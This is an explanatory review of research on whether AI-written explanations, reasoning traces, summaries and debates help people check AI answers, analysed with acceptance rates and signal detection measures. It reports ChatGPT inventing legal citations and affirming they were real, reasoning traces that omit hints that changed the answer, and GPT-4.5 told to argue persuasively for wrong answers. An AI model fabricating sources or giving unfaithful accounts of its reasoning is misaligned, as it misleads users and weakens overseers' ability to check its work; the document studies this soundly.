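# Do AI-Generated Explanations Help or Mislead People Checking AI Answers?

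## What it means for an explanation to help someone check an answer

AI systems usually support their answers with text, such as a justification, a record of intermediate steps, or a quotation. The person deciding whether an answer is right, the checker, may have little else to go on. Since before ChatGPT, researchers have tested whether this text helps checkers tell right answers from wrong ones or just makes them more likely to accept any answer. The results conflict. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reviewed about 25 earlier papers. Some found that explanations improved decisions, many found no benefit, and others found that explanations led people to follow the AI when it was wrong. Part of this conflict comes from differences in measurement.

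An experiment in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the position of someone checking an answer. Participants judged claims that other people had written to fool readers. One claim was that Joe Torre managed the New York Yankees to four World Series titles and ranks third in Major League Baseball history with 2,326 wins as a manager. Asked to explain why this was true, ChatGPT wrote that Torre managed the Yankees from 1996 to 2007, cited Wikipedia as evidence, and repeated that he ranks third. He actually ranks fifth. The rest of the explanation is accurate and reads like an encyclopedia entry, so a reader who doesn't follow baseball could reread it many times without finding the error. Participants saw it next to a second explanation, in which ChatGPT argued against the claim and gave the correct rank, but some still sided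 with the wrong one.

### The forms an explanation takes

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, give several kinds of explanation for one exam problem, which makes them easy to compare. The problem asks for the integral of x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2. The AI's answer, π²/4 − 2, is right.

The answer came from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that writes a long intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. The trace here includes a symmetry trick, doubts about the trick, a second derivation of it, two rounds of integration by parts, and closing remarks about the output format. A second model then condensed the trace into a summary that replaces the whole integration with the phrase "after performing the necessary calculations", which leaves a checker no steps of the integration to test. This omission matters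 because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appear to be summaries and withhold the raw traces, as Palod and colleagues point out.

A rationale is a justification that a model writes after the answer exists. Here, another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote it from a prompt containing the question, the answer and an instruction to explain why the answer is correct. The prompt gave the same instruction when the answer was wrong. A rationale like this is a one-sided explanation because it argues only for the AI's answer, whereas a two-sided explanation also gives arguments against it. Since the answer to the integral is right, the arguments against it describe mistakes somebody might have made, such as a sign error that would have led to option B.

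Explanations can also take forms that experiment didn't include. The AI can quote a passage from a source or write a critique that points out faults in an answer. Two AIs can also defend opposing answers in a debate, and then the checker, whom debate researchers call the judge, picks one.

### Faithful, convincing and useful

An explanation can be faithful, convincing, or useful for checking, and none of these properties guarantees another. A faithful explanation reports how the model actually reached its answer. An explanation is useful for checking if people who read it separate right answers from wrong ones better than people who don't.

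Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, explain that language models write fluent, agreeable prose that resembles human reasoning, so readers find it plausible whether or not it matches anything the model did. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, goes further and argues that a model's rationale is not a report of how it produced the answer at all. When a user asks a model why it gave an answer, the model runs again and predicts more text, without access to the earlier computation. Sarkar's example is the New York lawyers who filed a brief containing case citations that ChatGPT had made up. The lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that they were and that they could be found in the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. The reply was false but evidently convincing, though a lawyer who treated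 it as a lead and searched those databases would have caught the error.

Reasoning traces seem more likely to be faithful, because the model writes them before it answers, but researchers disagree about how faithful they are. A common test adds a hint to the question, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor favours one option, and looks at cases where the model switches to that option. If the trace never mentions the professor, it seems to have left out something that changed the answer. Earlier tests found low rates of faithfulness in Claude and DeepSeek-R1, and *Lie to Me* (2026) tests a wider range of open-weight reasoning models. However, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

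*Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares the concepts that most affect a model's answer with those its explanation mentions, and reports explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a more practical standard, under which an explanation is faithful if it helps an observer predict how the model will behave on related questions. It reports favourable results by that standard for models' explanations of their own behaviour.

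Fok and Weld argue that an explanation's faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the way the answer was reached, matters very little when the task is to judge a single answer. People often reach a conclusion by intuition and work out a justification later. That justification misreports how they reached the conclusion, but it may still show a reader whether the conclusion is right. Conversely, a printout of a large linear model's weights is as faithful as an explanation can be, but it doesn't help someone check a particular prediction. Herrewijnen and colleagues hold instead that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

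The disagreement seems to depend on how the checker uses the explanation. Someone who tests its steps or evidence can ignore where they came from. A checkable explanation is one that permits such testing without requiring the reader to be able to solve the whole problem. But a checker who treats the explanation as testimony about what the model did relies on that testimony being true. For example, "The model compared both contracts clause by clause, so it is probably right" is a bad inference if the model did not make that comparison.

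### Four outcomes and two rates

For a question with a known answer, a checker's decision can turn out in four ways.

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI answer is right | Correct acceptance | Wrong rejection (underreliance) |
| AI answer is wrong | False acceptance (overreliance) | Correct rejection |

Two rates describe the whole table. Let *h* be the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, then

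checking accuracy = *p*·*h* + (1 − *p*)·(1 − *f*).

The first term covers right answers that the checker accepts, and the second covers wrong answers that the checker rejects. The value of *p* depends on the AI, or on which questions the experimenter picked, not on the checker.

In a hypothetical experiment, checkers accept 69% of right answers and 31% of wrong ones without an explanation, and 84% and 50% with one. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the explanation raises the checkers' accuracy from 69% to about 81%, and a paper reporting this result would conclude that explanations help. If the AI is right half the time, the same explanation lowers the same checkers' accuracy from 69% to 67%, and the paper would conclude that explanations mislead.

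The crossing point is easy to find. Write Δ*h* and Δ*f* for the increases in the two rates. The explanation gains *p*·Δ*h* and loses (1 − *p*)·Δ*f*, and these are equal when

*p* = Δ*f* / (Δ*h* + Δ*f*).

The crossing point here is 0.19 / 0.34, or about 0.56. The explanation raises accuracy above that point and lowers it below. This assumes that the two kinds of error are equally bad. If one false acceptance does as much harm as three wrong rejections, as it might with a drug dose, Δ*f* is multiplied by three and the crossing point rises to about 0.79.

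The 81% is also odd because a person who accepted every answer unread from an AI that is right nine times in ten would score 90%. When *p* is high, accepting everything scores well, so an explanation can raise measured accuracy by leading people to accept more answers. Fok and Weld raise this worry about the studies in which explanations improved on unaided human decisions. The AI in those studies was much better than the humans, and the explanations may simply have persuaded people to defer to it. Palod and colleagues fixed their AI's accuracy at 50% for the same reason. With a nearly perfect AI, participants who trust everything do well under every condition, so comparing their scores can't reveal differences between the conditions.

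Some authors report another measure, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which Palod and colleagues call false trust. Unlike *f*, it depends on *p*. In the invented case with the explanation, *f* is 50% throughout, but false trust is about 6% at *p* = 0.9 and 37% at *p* = 0.5.

### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

Signal detection theory, the standard account of how observers pick out a signal from noise, can help describe what the explanation did to the checkers in the invented case. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, recommend using it to study human oversight. Suppose that every answer seems right to the checker to some degree. Right answers seem more convincing on average than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. The checker sets a threshold and accepts every answer above it.

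Discrimination is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in units of their spread. Its symbol is *d′*, and

*d′* = z(*h*) − z(*f*),

where z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.31) is about −0.5. The position of the line is the acceptance threshold. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, use the usual formula for it, *c* = −½[z(*h*) + z(*f*)], where a negative value means a lenient checker.

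In the invented case, *d′* is about 0.99 both before and after the explanation, while the threshold drops from 0 to −0.5. The explanation did not help the checkers tell right answers from wrong ones, but only made them more willing to accept an answer. Several experiments in which the AI argues for its own answer found something similar, with people accepting more right answers and more wrong ones.

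A lower threshold for accepting AI answers can be appropriate. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) conclude that people should lean towards accepting an AI adviser's answers when it is more accurate than they are, and towards rejecting them when it is less accurate. For the same reason, Fok and Weld object to calling every false acceptance a failure of judgement. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time, deferring is sensible even on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong. But a sentence stating the AI's track record could shift the threshold as well as an explanation could. To be useful for checking, explanations have to improve people's discrimination between right and wrong answers.

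Benk and Miller had 290 people decide whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, with simulated AI help that was right 70% of the time. Compared with no AI, a recommendation alone lowered the threshold by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation and uncertainty cues lowered it by 0.34. Neither accuracy nor discrimination differed reliably between the groups. This is close to the invented case, but their *d′* measures how well people spotted themes, not how well they told the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Berger and colleagues did measure how well people told good AI advice from bad, across 16 experimental conditions and about 50,000 decisions, most of them with explanations. They found no clear overall pattern in either discrimination or threshold. However, many of those explanations were highlighted words or heatmaps, so the result may not apply to paragraphs of fluent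 argument.

### Why ratings don't settle the matter

It would be much cheaper to ask people whether an explanation helped. The trouble is that their answers track something else.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked people whether the fat content of a plate of food exceeded a given percentage. A simulated AI recommended an answer and explained it with either a list of the main ingredients it had recognised or photographs of four similar plates. Of the 65 people who saw both, about two thirds trusted the ingredient lists more and found them more helpful. When the AI was right, people did about equally well with either explanation (81% of decisions correct with the lists, 78% with the photographs). When it was wrong, they were correct 48% of the time with the lists and 63% with the photographs. These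 averages give a *d′*, a measure of how well people told the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, of roughly 0.8 for the lists and 1.1 for the photographs. So most people preferred the explanation that left them worse at checking. Overall accuracy would not have shown this, because it did not differ significantly between the two.

The same team ran a second version in which participants had to predict what the AI would decide. This time participants preferred the photographs, and they were equally accurate with either explanation. This weakens the case for using predictability, which *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* proposes as the standard for faithfulness, as a stand-in for how useful an explanation is for checking answers.

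Helpfulness ratings in the exam-problem experiment have a similar flaw. After each problem, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes in 83% of responses about the one-sided rationale and 56.5% of responses about the reasoning trace, even though the rationale came from a model that had not solved the problem and the trace came from the one that had. The rationale also didn't make people better at checking answers. They judged 58.3% of answers correctly with it and 60.4% with the trace, a gap too small to mean much with 25 people in each group.

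People can also become more confident without becoming more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people visual puzzles. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could revise their answer each time. After they saw the AI's answer, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8%, while mean confidence on a five-point scale went from 3.66 to 3.61. After they saw the explanation, confidence rose to 3.81, but accuracy did not improve (48.8%).

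### Compared with what?

Those three stages also show that the apparent benefit of an explanation depends on what it is compared with. The explanation stage had a gain of about 12 points over no help, but no gain over the AI's answer alone. The table gives the share of correct decisions in three of the experiments.

| Experiment | No help | AI answer alone | Answer with explanation | Source passages alone |
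|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues, fat content | 46% | 68% | 74% | – |
| Cohen and colleagues, visual puzzles | 37% | 50% | 49% | – |
| Si and colleagues, factual claims | 59% | – | 74% | 73% |

An explanation nearly always reveals the AI's answer, so comparing people who see an explanation with people who get no help also measures the effect of the answer itself. In the fat-content experiment, the answer accounts for 22 points of the 28-point difference. The experiment on factual claims had no group that saw only the answer, but ChatGPT's verdicts were right on 78% of the claims. Participants who copied the verdicts without reading the explanations would therefore have scored about 78%, slightly better than those who read them.

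Staged designs isolate the effect of the explanation most cleanly, since the same person faces the same puzzle with and without it. But they may understate that effect, because people who have committed to an answer tend to keep it. In the data that Berger and colleagues pooled, people who disagreed with the AI when it was right switched to its answer only 34% of the time. Most chatbot users see the answer and the argument together, so they have no earlier answer of their own to defend.

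Comparing an explanation with its source text is a tougher test than comparing it with no help, because the checker could often have read the source instead. Si and colleagues gave ChatGPT ten Wikipedia passages for each claim and had it write an explanation from them. One group of participants received the explanations and another received the passages. The explanations had a 15-point advantage over no help but only a one-point advantage over the passages, a difference well within the range of chance.

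## Experiments in which the AI argues for its own answer

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested on three tasks whether an explanation adds anything to an AI's answer. On two of them, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

Bansal and colleagues worried, as Fok and Weld later did, that people in earlier studies may have improved simply by deferring to an AI more accurate than they were. In one of those studies, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with an AI that explained itself, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. So Bansal and colleagues picked questions on which the AI was about as accurate as an ordinary person, which gave people much less reason to copy it.

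In two of the tasks, one using beer reviews and the other book reviews, participants decided whether each of 50 reviews was mostly positive or negative. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews. The third task used 20 questions from a preparation book for the LSAT, the American law school admission test, which requires logical reasoning but no specialist knowledge. The AI answered 65% of these correctly, and people in a pilot study answered 67% correctly. Participants earned money for each correct decision and learned after each one whether they were right. In the review tasks, they also earned a bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy, which they could not do by always copying the AI's answers. About 100 people completed each condition.

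The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. This is a harder baseline to beat than the answer alone, because a confidence score already gives some warning of errors. Other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that counted most towards the AI's verdict. In one example, the AI wrongly classed a book review as positive, with 62.7% confidence. A reader who saw only the most positive sentence highlighted could easily have stopped there and missed the negative ending. For the LSAT, no software available at the time could write usable arguments, so one of the researchers wrote them. The researcher condensed the preparation book's explanation of the right option to two sentences at most, then made up a supporting argument of the same length and tone for each wrong option. These LSAT arguments are the part of the experiment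 most like what a chatbot now writes.

None of the explanations significantly improved overall accuracy. On the beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time with the confidence score alone and 88% with highlighting added. But on both the beer reviews and the LSAT, people did better with an explanation when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong.

The explanations must have raised acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones. By the formula for the crossing point, when an AI is right 84% of the time, an explanation produces no net change only if it raises false acceptances by about five times as many percentage points as correct acceptances. This can happen even if people are no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. If they already accept nearly every right answer, becoming more willing to accept any answer can raise their acceptance rate only slightly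 for right answers but much more for wrong ones.

The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book, people who saw highlighting did about 5% better than people who saw only the confidence score. Bansal and colleagues suggest this was because most of the AI's mistakes on books were ones that most people could spot unaided. Participants may have learned to discount the AI after watching it fail on easy reviews. One wrote that they had tried to follow the AI for a few rounds but gave up after two wrong answers.

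Of the participants whose comments the researchers analysed, 42% said they had used the explanations, 9% said they had used them to read faster, and only 5% said they had used them to check the AI's reasoning.

Bansal and colleagues also tried a remedy in which the AI gave a two-sided explanation when it was less confident than usual and otherwise argued only for its own answer. People agreed with the AI less often on the uncertain items, but they were no more accurate overall. This may be because the AI was still right on 18 of the 25 reviews in each set where it was less confident, so a reader who becomes equally suspicious of all 25 will reject more right answers than wrong ones. On the LSAT, a reader who rejects the AI's option must also choose among three others.

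### Making the prose more persuasive

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write the explanations and varied how persuasive they were meant to be.

In one experiment, 320 participants each read a table of facts about a person. Half predicted whether a student had passed a course, and half predicted whether an adult earned more than a certain income. One student, for example, was 17, studied five to ten hours a week, had never failed a class and had been absent twice. Some participants saw only GPT-4o's prediction. The rest also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style, which appeared word by word, as in a chatbot. GPT-4o was right about two thirds of the time on the students and about three quarters on the incomes.

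Marusich and colleagues predicted that accuracy would fall as the explanations became more persuasive, but they found no reliable difference in accuracy between the four groups. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. More persuasive explanations did not increase this further, and people given the extremely persuasive texts followed the AI somewhat less often than those given neutral ones. They also took the longest to decide. They may have found the extreme texts unconvincing, since these contained a good deal of exaggerated and manipulative language.

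In an unplanned analysis, the researchers separated right predictions from wrong ones. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right, so they had some ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones. With an explanation, people followed the AI more overall, but much of the increase came on wrong predictions. This seems similar to the pattern on the beer reviews and the LSAT, though explanations may also have made people somewhat worse at telling when the AI was right. With only 40 people in each combination of task and style, the size of the effect is uncertain.

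Part of the reason may be that these explanations contained no new information. GPT-4o worked from the same kind of facts the participants had, so its explanations could only be about which facts mattered most. Participants had no calculation or source to check. The explanations could still make a prediction seem better founded than it was. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), cited by Marusich and colleagues, found that people who see a language model's explanations tend to overestimate its accuracy.

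### Five formats on the same exam problems

The experiment by Palod and colleagues is the most useful for comparing the formats that people meet in current chatbots, because it tested five of them in the same way. The problems came from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. The researchers chose high school graduates as participants because they would know enough to follow an argument about an integral, but most would not know enough to solve it themselves. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Four of the problems were the same for everyone.

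The last two columns of the table below show discrimination (*d′*) and the acceptance threshold (*c*), calculated from the published acceptance rates.

| What the checker saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
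| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

People who saw only the AI's answer were close to guessing whether it was correct, as the researchers had intended. Those who also saw any of the four kinds of text, including the one-sided explanation, were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

Palod and colleagues summarise their results differently. In their abstract, they call reasoning traces and one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative", and say that only the two-sided explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. That description is defensible for one-sided explanations, since people who read them accepted more right answers and more wrong ones, but it doesn't fit the reasoning trace. People who saw the trace accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers than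 people who saw the answer alone, and almost the same share of the wrong ones. Their *d′* was slightly higher than that of people who read two-sided explanations.

The paper also reports that traces and one-sided explanations raised false trust (the share of accepted answers that were wrong) compared with the answer alone. But its figures show a decrease, from 47.3% with the answer alone to 43.9% with a one-sided explanation and 41.9% with a trace. Palod and colleagues attribute the high figure for the answer alone to participants' inability to judge an answer shown without an explanation. That is reasonable, but the explanations still have to be compared with that condition.

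Unlike the trace and the one-sided explanation, which both made people more lenient, the two-sided explanation left people about as ready to accept an answer as those who saw the answer alone. As a result, the two-sided group had the fewest false acceptances. A possible mechanism is that the case against a wrong answer can include a real mistake, while the case against a right answer can include only hypothetical ones, like the sign error in the integral example. A reader who can't solve the problem may still notice which side is more specific.

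#### How much of this could be chance

Each condition had about 25 people and therefore about 100 judgements of wrong answers. False acceptances differed by 7 points between the trace and the two-sided explanation, and the standard error of that difference is also about 7 points, so a gap this large would often appear even if the two formats had identical effects. If all judgements are treated as independent, each *d′* value has a standard error of about 0.18, so even the difference between the trace (0.57) and the answer alone (0.16) is only about one and a half times its standard error.

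In their appendix, Palod and colleagues report regressions that allow for differences between participants and between problems, which makes for a more sensitive test. They compared every other format with the two-sided explanation. Two of the results on checking were significant:

- The odds of a correct judgement were 28% lower with the answer alone than with a two-sided explanation (*p* = 0.032).
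- The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 73% higher with a one-sided explanation than with a two-sided one (*p* = 0.017).

Accuracy did not detectably differ between the trace and the two-sided explanation (odds ratio 1.01, *p* = 0.93), and the difference in false acceptances was not significant (*p* = 0.14). Every comparison in the appendix was with the two-sided explanation, so none tested the trace against the answer alone. The claim that only the two-sided format helps therefore depends partly on which comparisons the researchers ran.

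There were twelve such comparisons on checking. If no format had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be almost one half. The two significant results are also fairly weak, and for both, the interval around the difference before regression adjustment includes zero. The experiment gives some reason to prefer two-sided explanations to one-sided ones, but almost none to prefer them to reasoning traces, except where false acceptances are especially harmful.

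How harmful false acceptances must be for the two-sided explanation to be the better choice depends on how often the AI is right. Compared with the two-sided explanation, the trace raised both correct and false acceptances by about 7 points, so the two formats tie when the AI is right about half the time, as it was in Palod and colleagues' experiment. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the same rates would give 72% correct judgements with the trace and 66% with the two-sided explanation. If a false acceptance does three times as much harm as a wrong rejection, the two-sided explanation is better for any AI that is right less than about three quarters of the time.

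#### Who benefited

Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew how to solve the problem, might solve it with more time, or could not solve it. Each format had about 200 judgements, so dividing them by these three responses leaves small groups, but the pattern is suggestive.

| Share of correct judgements | Knew the solution | Might solve it | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
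| Answer alone | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who said they knew the solution did best with no explanation, presumably because they could compare the AI's answer with their own. The one-sided explanation seems to have helped mainly people who might have solved the problem themselves. With it, people who could not solve the problem judged 51.2% of answers correctly, barely better than chance. This makes sense if an argument is useful only to readers who can find where it goes wrong.

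The published percentages can be used to calculate acceptance rates for people who did and didn't find the text helpful. Oddly, those who found the reasoning trace helpful were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. They accepted about 89% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones, a *d′* of only 0.2. Those who found it unhelpful accepted about 53% and 22%, a *d′* of about 0.8. For two-sided explanations the order reverses, with a *d′* of roughly 0.7 for people who found them helpful and close to zero for people who didn't.

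Readers who follow a trace comfortably may tend to go along with it, while those who get stuck become suspicious, sometimes with good reason. But participants gave these ratings after making their judgements, so the ratings may partly be a result of the judgements. Someone who had just decided that an answer was wrong would naturally say the reasoning hadn't helped. That would explain the large difference in how many answers the two groups accepted. It is less clear why it would make one group better at telling right answers from wrong ones, though the numbers are small enough that this second difference could be due to chance.

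### What an answer does without an argument

In all of these experiments the comparison group has already seen the AI's answer, so the results don't measure the effect of the answer itself. That effect can be very large. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro measured it in five experiments with 3,132 people (*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, 2026).

The researchers asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. They chose details that people seldom write about online, so that the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would make up an answer. It was wrong almost every time. Participants could always say that they didn't know. Some had no AI, while others could ask for the model's answer or, in the last experiment, saw it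 automatically. The researchers had told the model to answer briefly, so participants saw little argument for its answers.

The table shows the results of the three largest experiments when participants had no money at stake. The wrong answers are what remains after subtracting the other two columns from the total.

| | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no AI | 17% | 28% | 55% |
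| Study 2, AI on request | 1% | 10% | 89% |
| Study 3, no AI | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| Study 3, AI on request | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| Study 4, no AI | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| Study 4, AI answer always shown | 1% | 7% | 92% |

Access to the AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers, but it also reduced the number of right ones. In each experiment, between 17 and 20 points of the increase in wrong answers came from a drop in right answers. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that people must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. Average confidence, measured only in Study 2, rose from 30 to 76 on a scale of 100.

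Participants with the AI consulted it less and answered more accurately when they gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". In Study 4, their share of right answers rose from 7% to 14% and their share of "I don't know" from 1% to 7%. Both shares were still far below those of people without the AI.

These experiments can't show whether people discriminate between good and bad advice, because there was hardly any good advice to accept. Participants also weren't foolish to rely on a system that, for all they knew, was usually right. But seeing an AI's answer seems to make people much less likely to leave a question open or ask somebody else, as they could outside the laboratory. The usual design hides this drawback because participants have to give an answer. Palod and colleagues asked for a yes or a no, and Bansal and colleagues asked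 participants to choose one of the options. A checker who has no idea whether an answer is right must then guess, and the guess may count as a correct acceptance.

### The argument and the answer, separated

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested 420 psychology students to see how much an argument adds to the effect of a short answer when the listener has good reason to resist.

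The students first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, and rated their confidence. An AI then advised them on five of the questions. Some students saw only a single line that named an answer as correct. The others chatted for up to five minutes with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could and had allowed to make things up. The fifth question was always the one that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and on that question the AI always recommended the wrong answer.

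The bare one-line answer led 17% of students to give up their right answer, and the conversation led 42% to do so. The AI's arguing therefore accounted for more of the false acceptances than the bare answer did.

On the four earlier questions, however, Jones and colleagues found that arguments helped. The AI argued for the right answer with some students and for the wrong one with others. Among students who had disagreed with the AI and received no feedback about who was right, the conversation persuaded 81% when the AI's answer was right and 48% when it was wrong. A single line stating the answer persuaded 25% and 32%, respectively. Students who saw only the answer couldn't tell good advice from bad (*d′* slightly below zero), but those who heard the argument could to some extent (*d′* of about 0.9).

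This analysis was exploratory. Since these were all disagreements, the students who heard a true answer had been confidently wrong, and those who heard a false answer had been confidently right. People who are confidently right probably have better reasons for their view and can defend it better, which complicates the comparison. But the same was true of the students who got the single line, and they showed no such difference. The better reasons seem to have mattered only when there was an exchange of arguments.

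The benefit disappeared when people did not already have a firm view. Jones and colleagues ended their first experiment with a question each student was unsure about, with confidence averaging 21%. GPT-4.5 persuaded these students 76% of the time when it was right and 82% of the time when it was wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The students had little to test the argument against, much like the people in the exam-problem experiment who read a one-sided explanation of a problem they could not solve.

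Another experiment suggests that people may find it harder to tell when a more persuasive adviser is right. Either GPT-5 or another participant tried to change people's minds about answers they were fairly confident of. On the final question, human advisers succeeded 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood, giving their listeners a *d′* of about 0.8. GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time, a *d′* of about 0.4. Human advisers succeeded least often, 26% of the time, when they had to defend a false answer that they themselves had rejected. A weak argument for a wrong answer helps people reject it, and a fluent model may seldom make one. This remains a hypothesis, because the difference in *d′* between GPT-5 and the humans was not statistically significant.

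Differences in feedback also make these experiments harder to compare. After four conversations in which GPT-4.5 had argued for a wrong answer, it still persuaded 48% of the students who had never learned the correct answers, but only 21% of those who had learned them after each conversation. Participants in the Bansal and Marusich experiments got feedback after every decision, so they had a chance to notice that the AI was unreliable. People checking an AI's work usually get no such feedback, or get it much later. One-sided arguments may therefore do more harm in ordinary use than those two experiments suggest.

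### The pooled evidence

According to Marusich and colleagues, a meta-analysis by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) found that explanations based on rules or feature importance often failed to improve decisions beyond the AI's prediction alone. Those explanations are more like the highlighted beer reviews than a chatbot's paragraphs, but Marusich and colleagues got the same result for overall accuracy with GPT-4o's prose.

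Average accuracy can stay the same because people ignore the explanations, or because the explanations lead them to accept more right answers and more wrong ones, in proportions that cancel out. The second seems to have happened with the beer reviews, which a meta-analysis of accuracy would record as showing no effect. Whether the gains and losses cancel also depends on how often the AI is right, so anyone pooling results on checking would need separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. Palod and colleagues give both rates in full, but Bansal and colleagues and Marusich and colleagues show them mainly in charts.

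## Why explanations help on some tasks and not others

The students in Jones and colleagues' experiments could judge GPT-4.5's arguments when they already held a firm view, but not when they were unsure. Researchers have proposed three accounts of why the same kind of text can help one checker and mislead another. The difference may depend on whether the text contains any evidence about the answer, whether the reader can use the text to verify the answer, or whether doing so is worth the effort.

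### Explanations as evidence

An explanation is evidence about an answer only if it would probably have looked different had the answer been wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, gives the size of the change it should make to a checker's confidence:

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(text | right) / P(text | wrong).

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often such text accompanies right answers with how often it accompanies wrong ones. "Text" here can mean any feature the checker notices.

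Suppose a checker is 80% confident in an answer, which means odds of 4 to 1 that it is right. If the AI's explanations are equally polished for right and wrong answers, polish is not evidence either way, and the checker should stay at 80%. But suppose 5% of its explanations for right answers contain a contradiction, compared with 40% for wrong answers. A contradiction then multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.40, or one eighth, so the odds fall from 4 to 0.5 and confidence falls to 33%. Finding no contradiction favors the answer, but more weakly. It multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, which raises confidence to about 86%.

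A checker who rejected only the answers with contradictory explanations would judge 84% of answers correctly, compared with 80% for one who accepted every answer. This gain depends on careful reading. If the checker also misreads 10% of the consistent explanations as contradictory, an answer whose explanation seems contradictory is still 56% likely to be right, so the checker might as well accept every answer without reading the explanations, unless false acceptances are especially harmful.

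Bansal and colleagues' LSAT arguments and Palod and colleagues' rationales took much the same form for right and wrong answers, so their style probably carried little evidence of which answers were right. Any useful evidence had to be in the content. In a related experiment in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), 136 people saw human and machine explanations of right and wrong answers. Higher ratings for satisfaction, trust and helpfulness went with lower performance. The researchers suggest that an effective explanation can make people do worse when it supports a wrong answer.

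Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an explanation often adds nothing for a perfect reasoner. If an AI computes its explanation from the inputs and its own answer, a reasoner who has both, and who knows how they relate to the truth, already has all the information in the explanation, because rewriting information can't add to it. In the exam problem, for example, the question alone determines the value of the integral, and a derivation helps only people who can't easily work it out. Such explanations can help only because human readers don't extract everything the question contains.

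Guo and colleagues also used hospital records and chest X-rays to calculate how much four common kinds of explanation could contribute to a medical decision. A perfect reasoner who used all the patient information would score about 25% higher than one who treated every patient alike. The gain was much smaller for a reasoner who had only an explanation, whether it marked influential features or showed a similar patient. A doctor would still have to get most of the evidence from the X-ray and the record.

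The proof doesn't apply when the AI has information that the checker lacks, such as a document it has retrieved. An explanation can then pass on new evidence.

### Explanations that let the reader verify an answer

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps people make decisions to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. They set a high standard for success, complementary performance, which means that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

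Their main example is a maze. The AI says whether a path leads from the entrance to the exit, and its explanation is a line drawn along the path. Without the line, a person must either trust the AI or solve the maze. With it, the person only has to check that the line never crosses a wall, and needs to search for a path only when the AI got the maze wrong. Many mathematical problems also have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check, and researchers who study debate between AIs hope to exploit the same difference.

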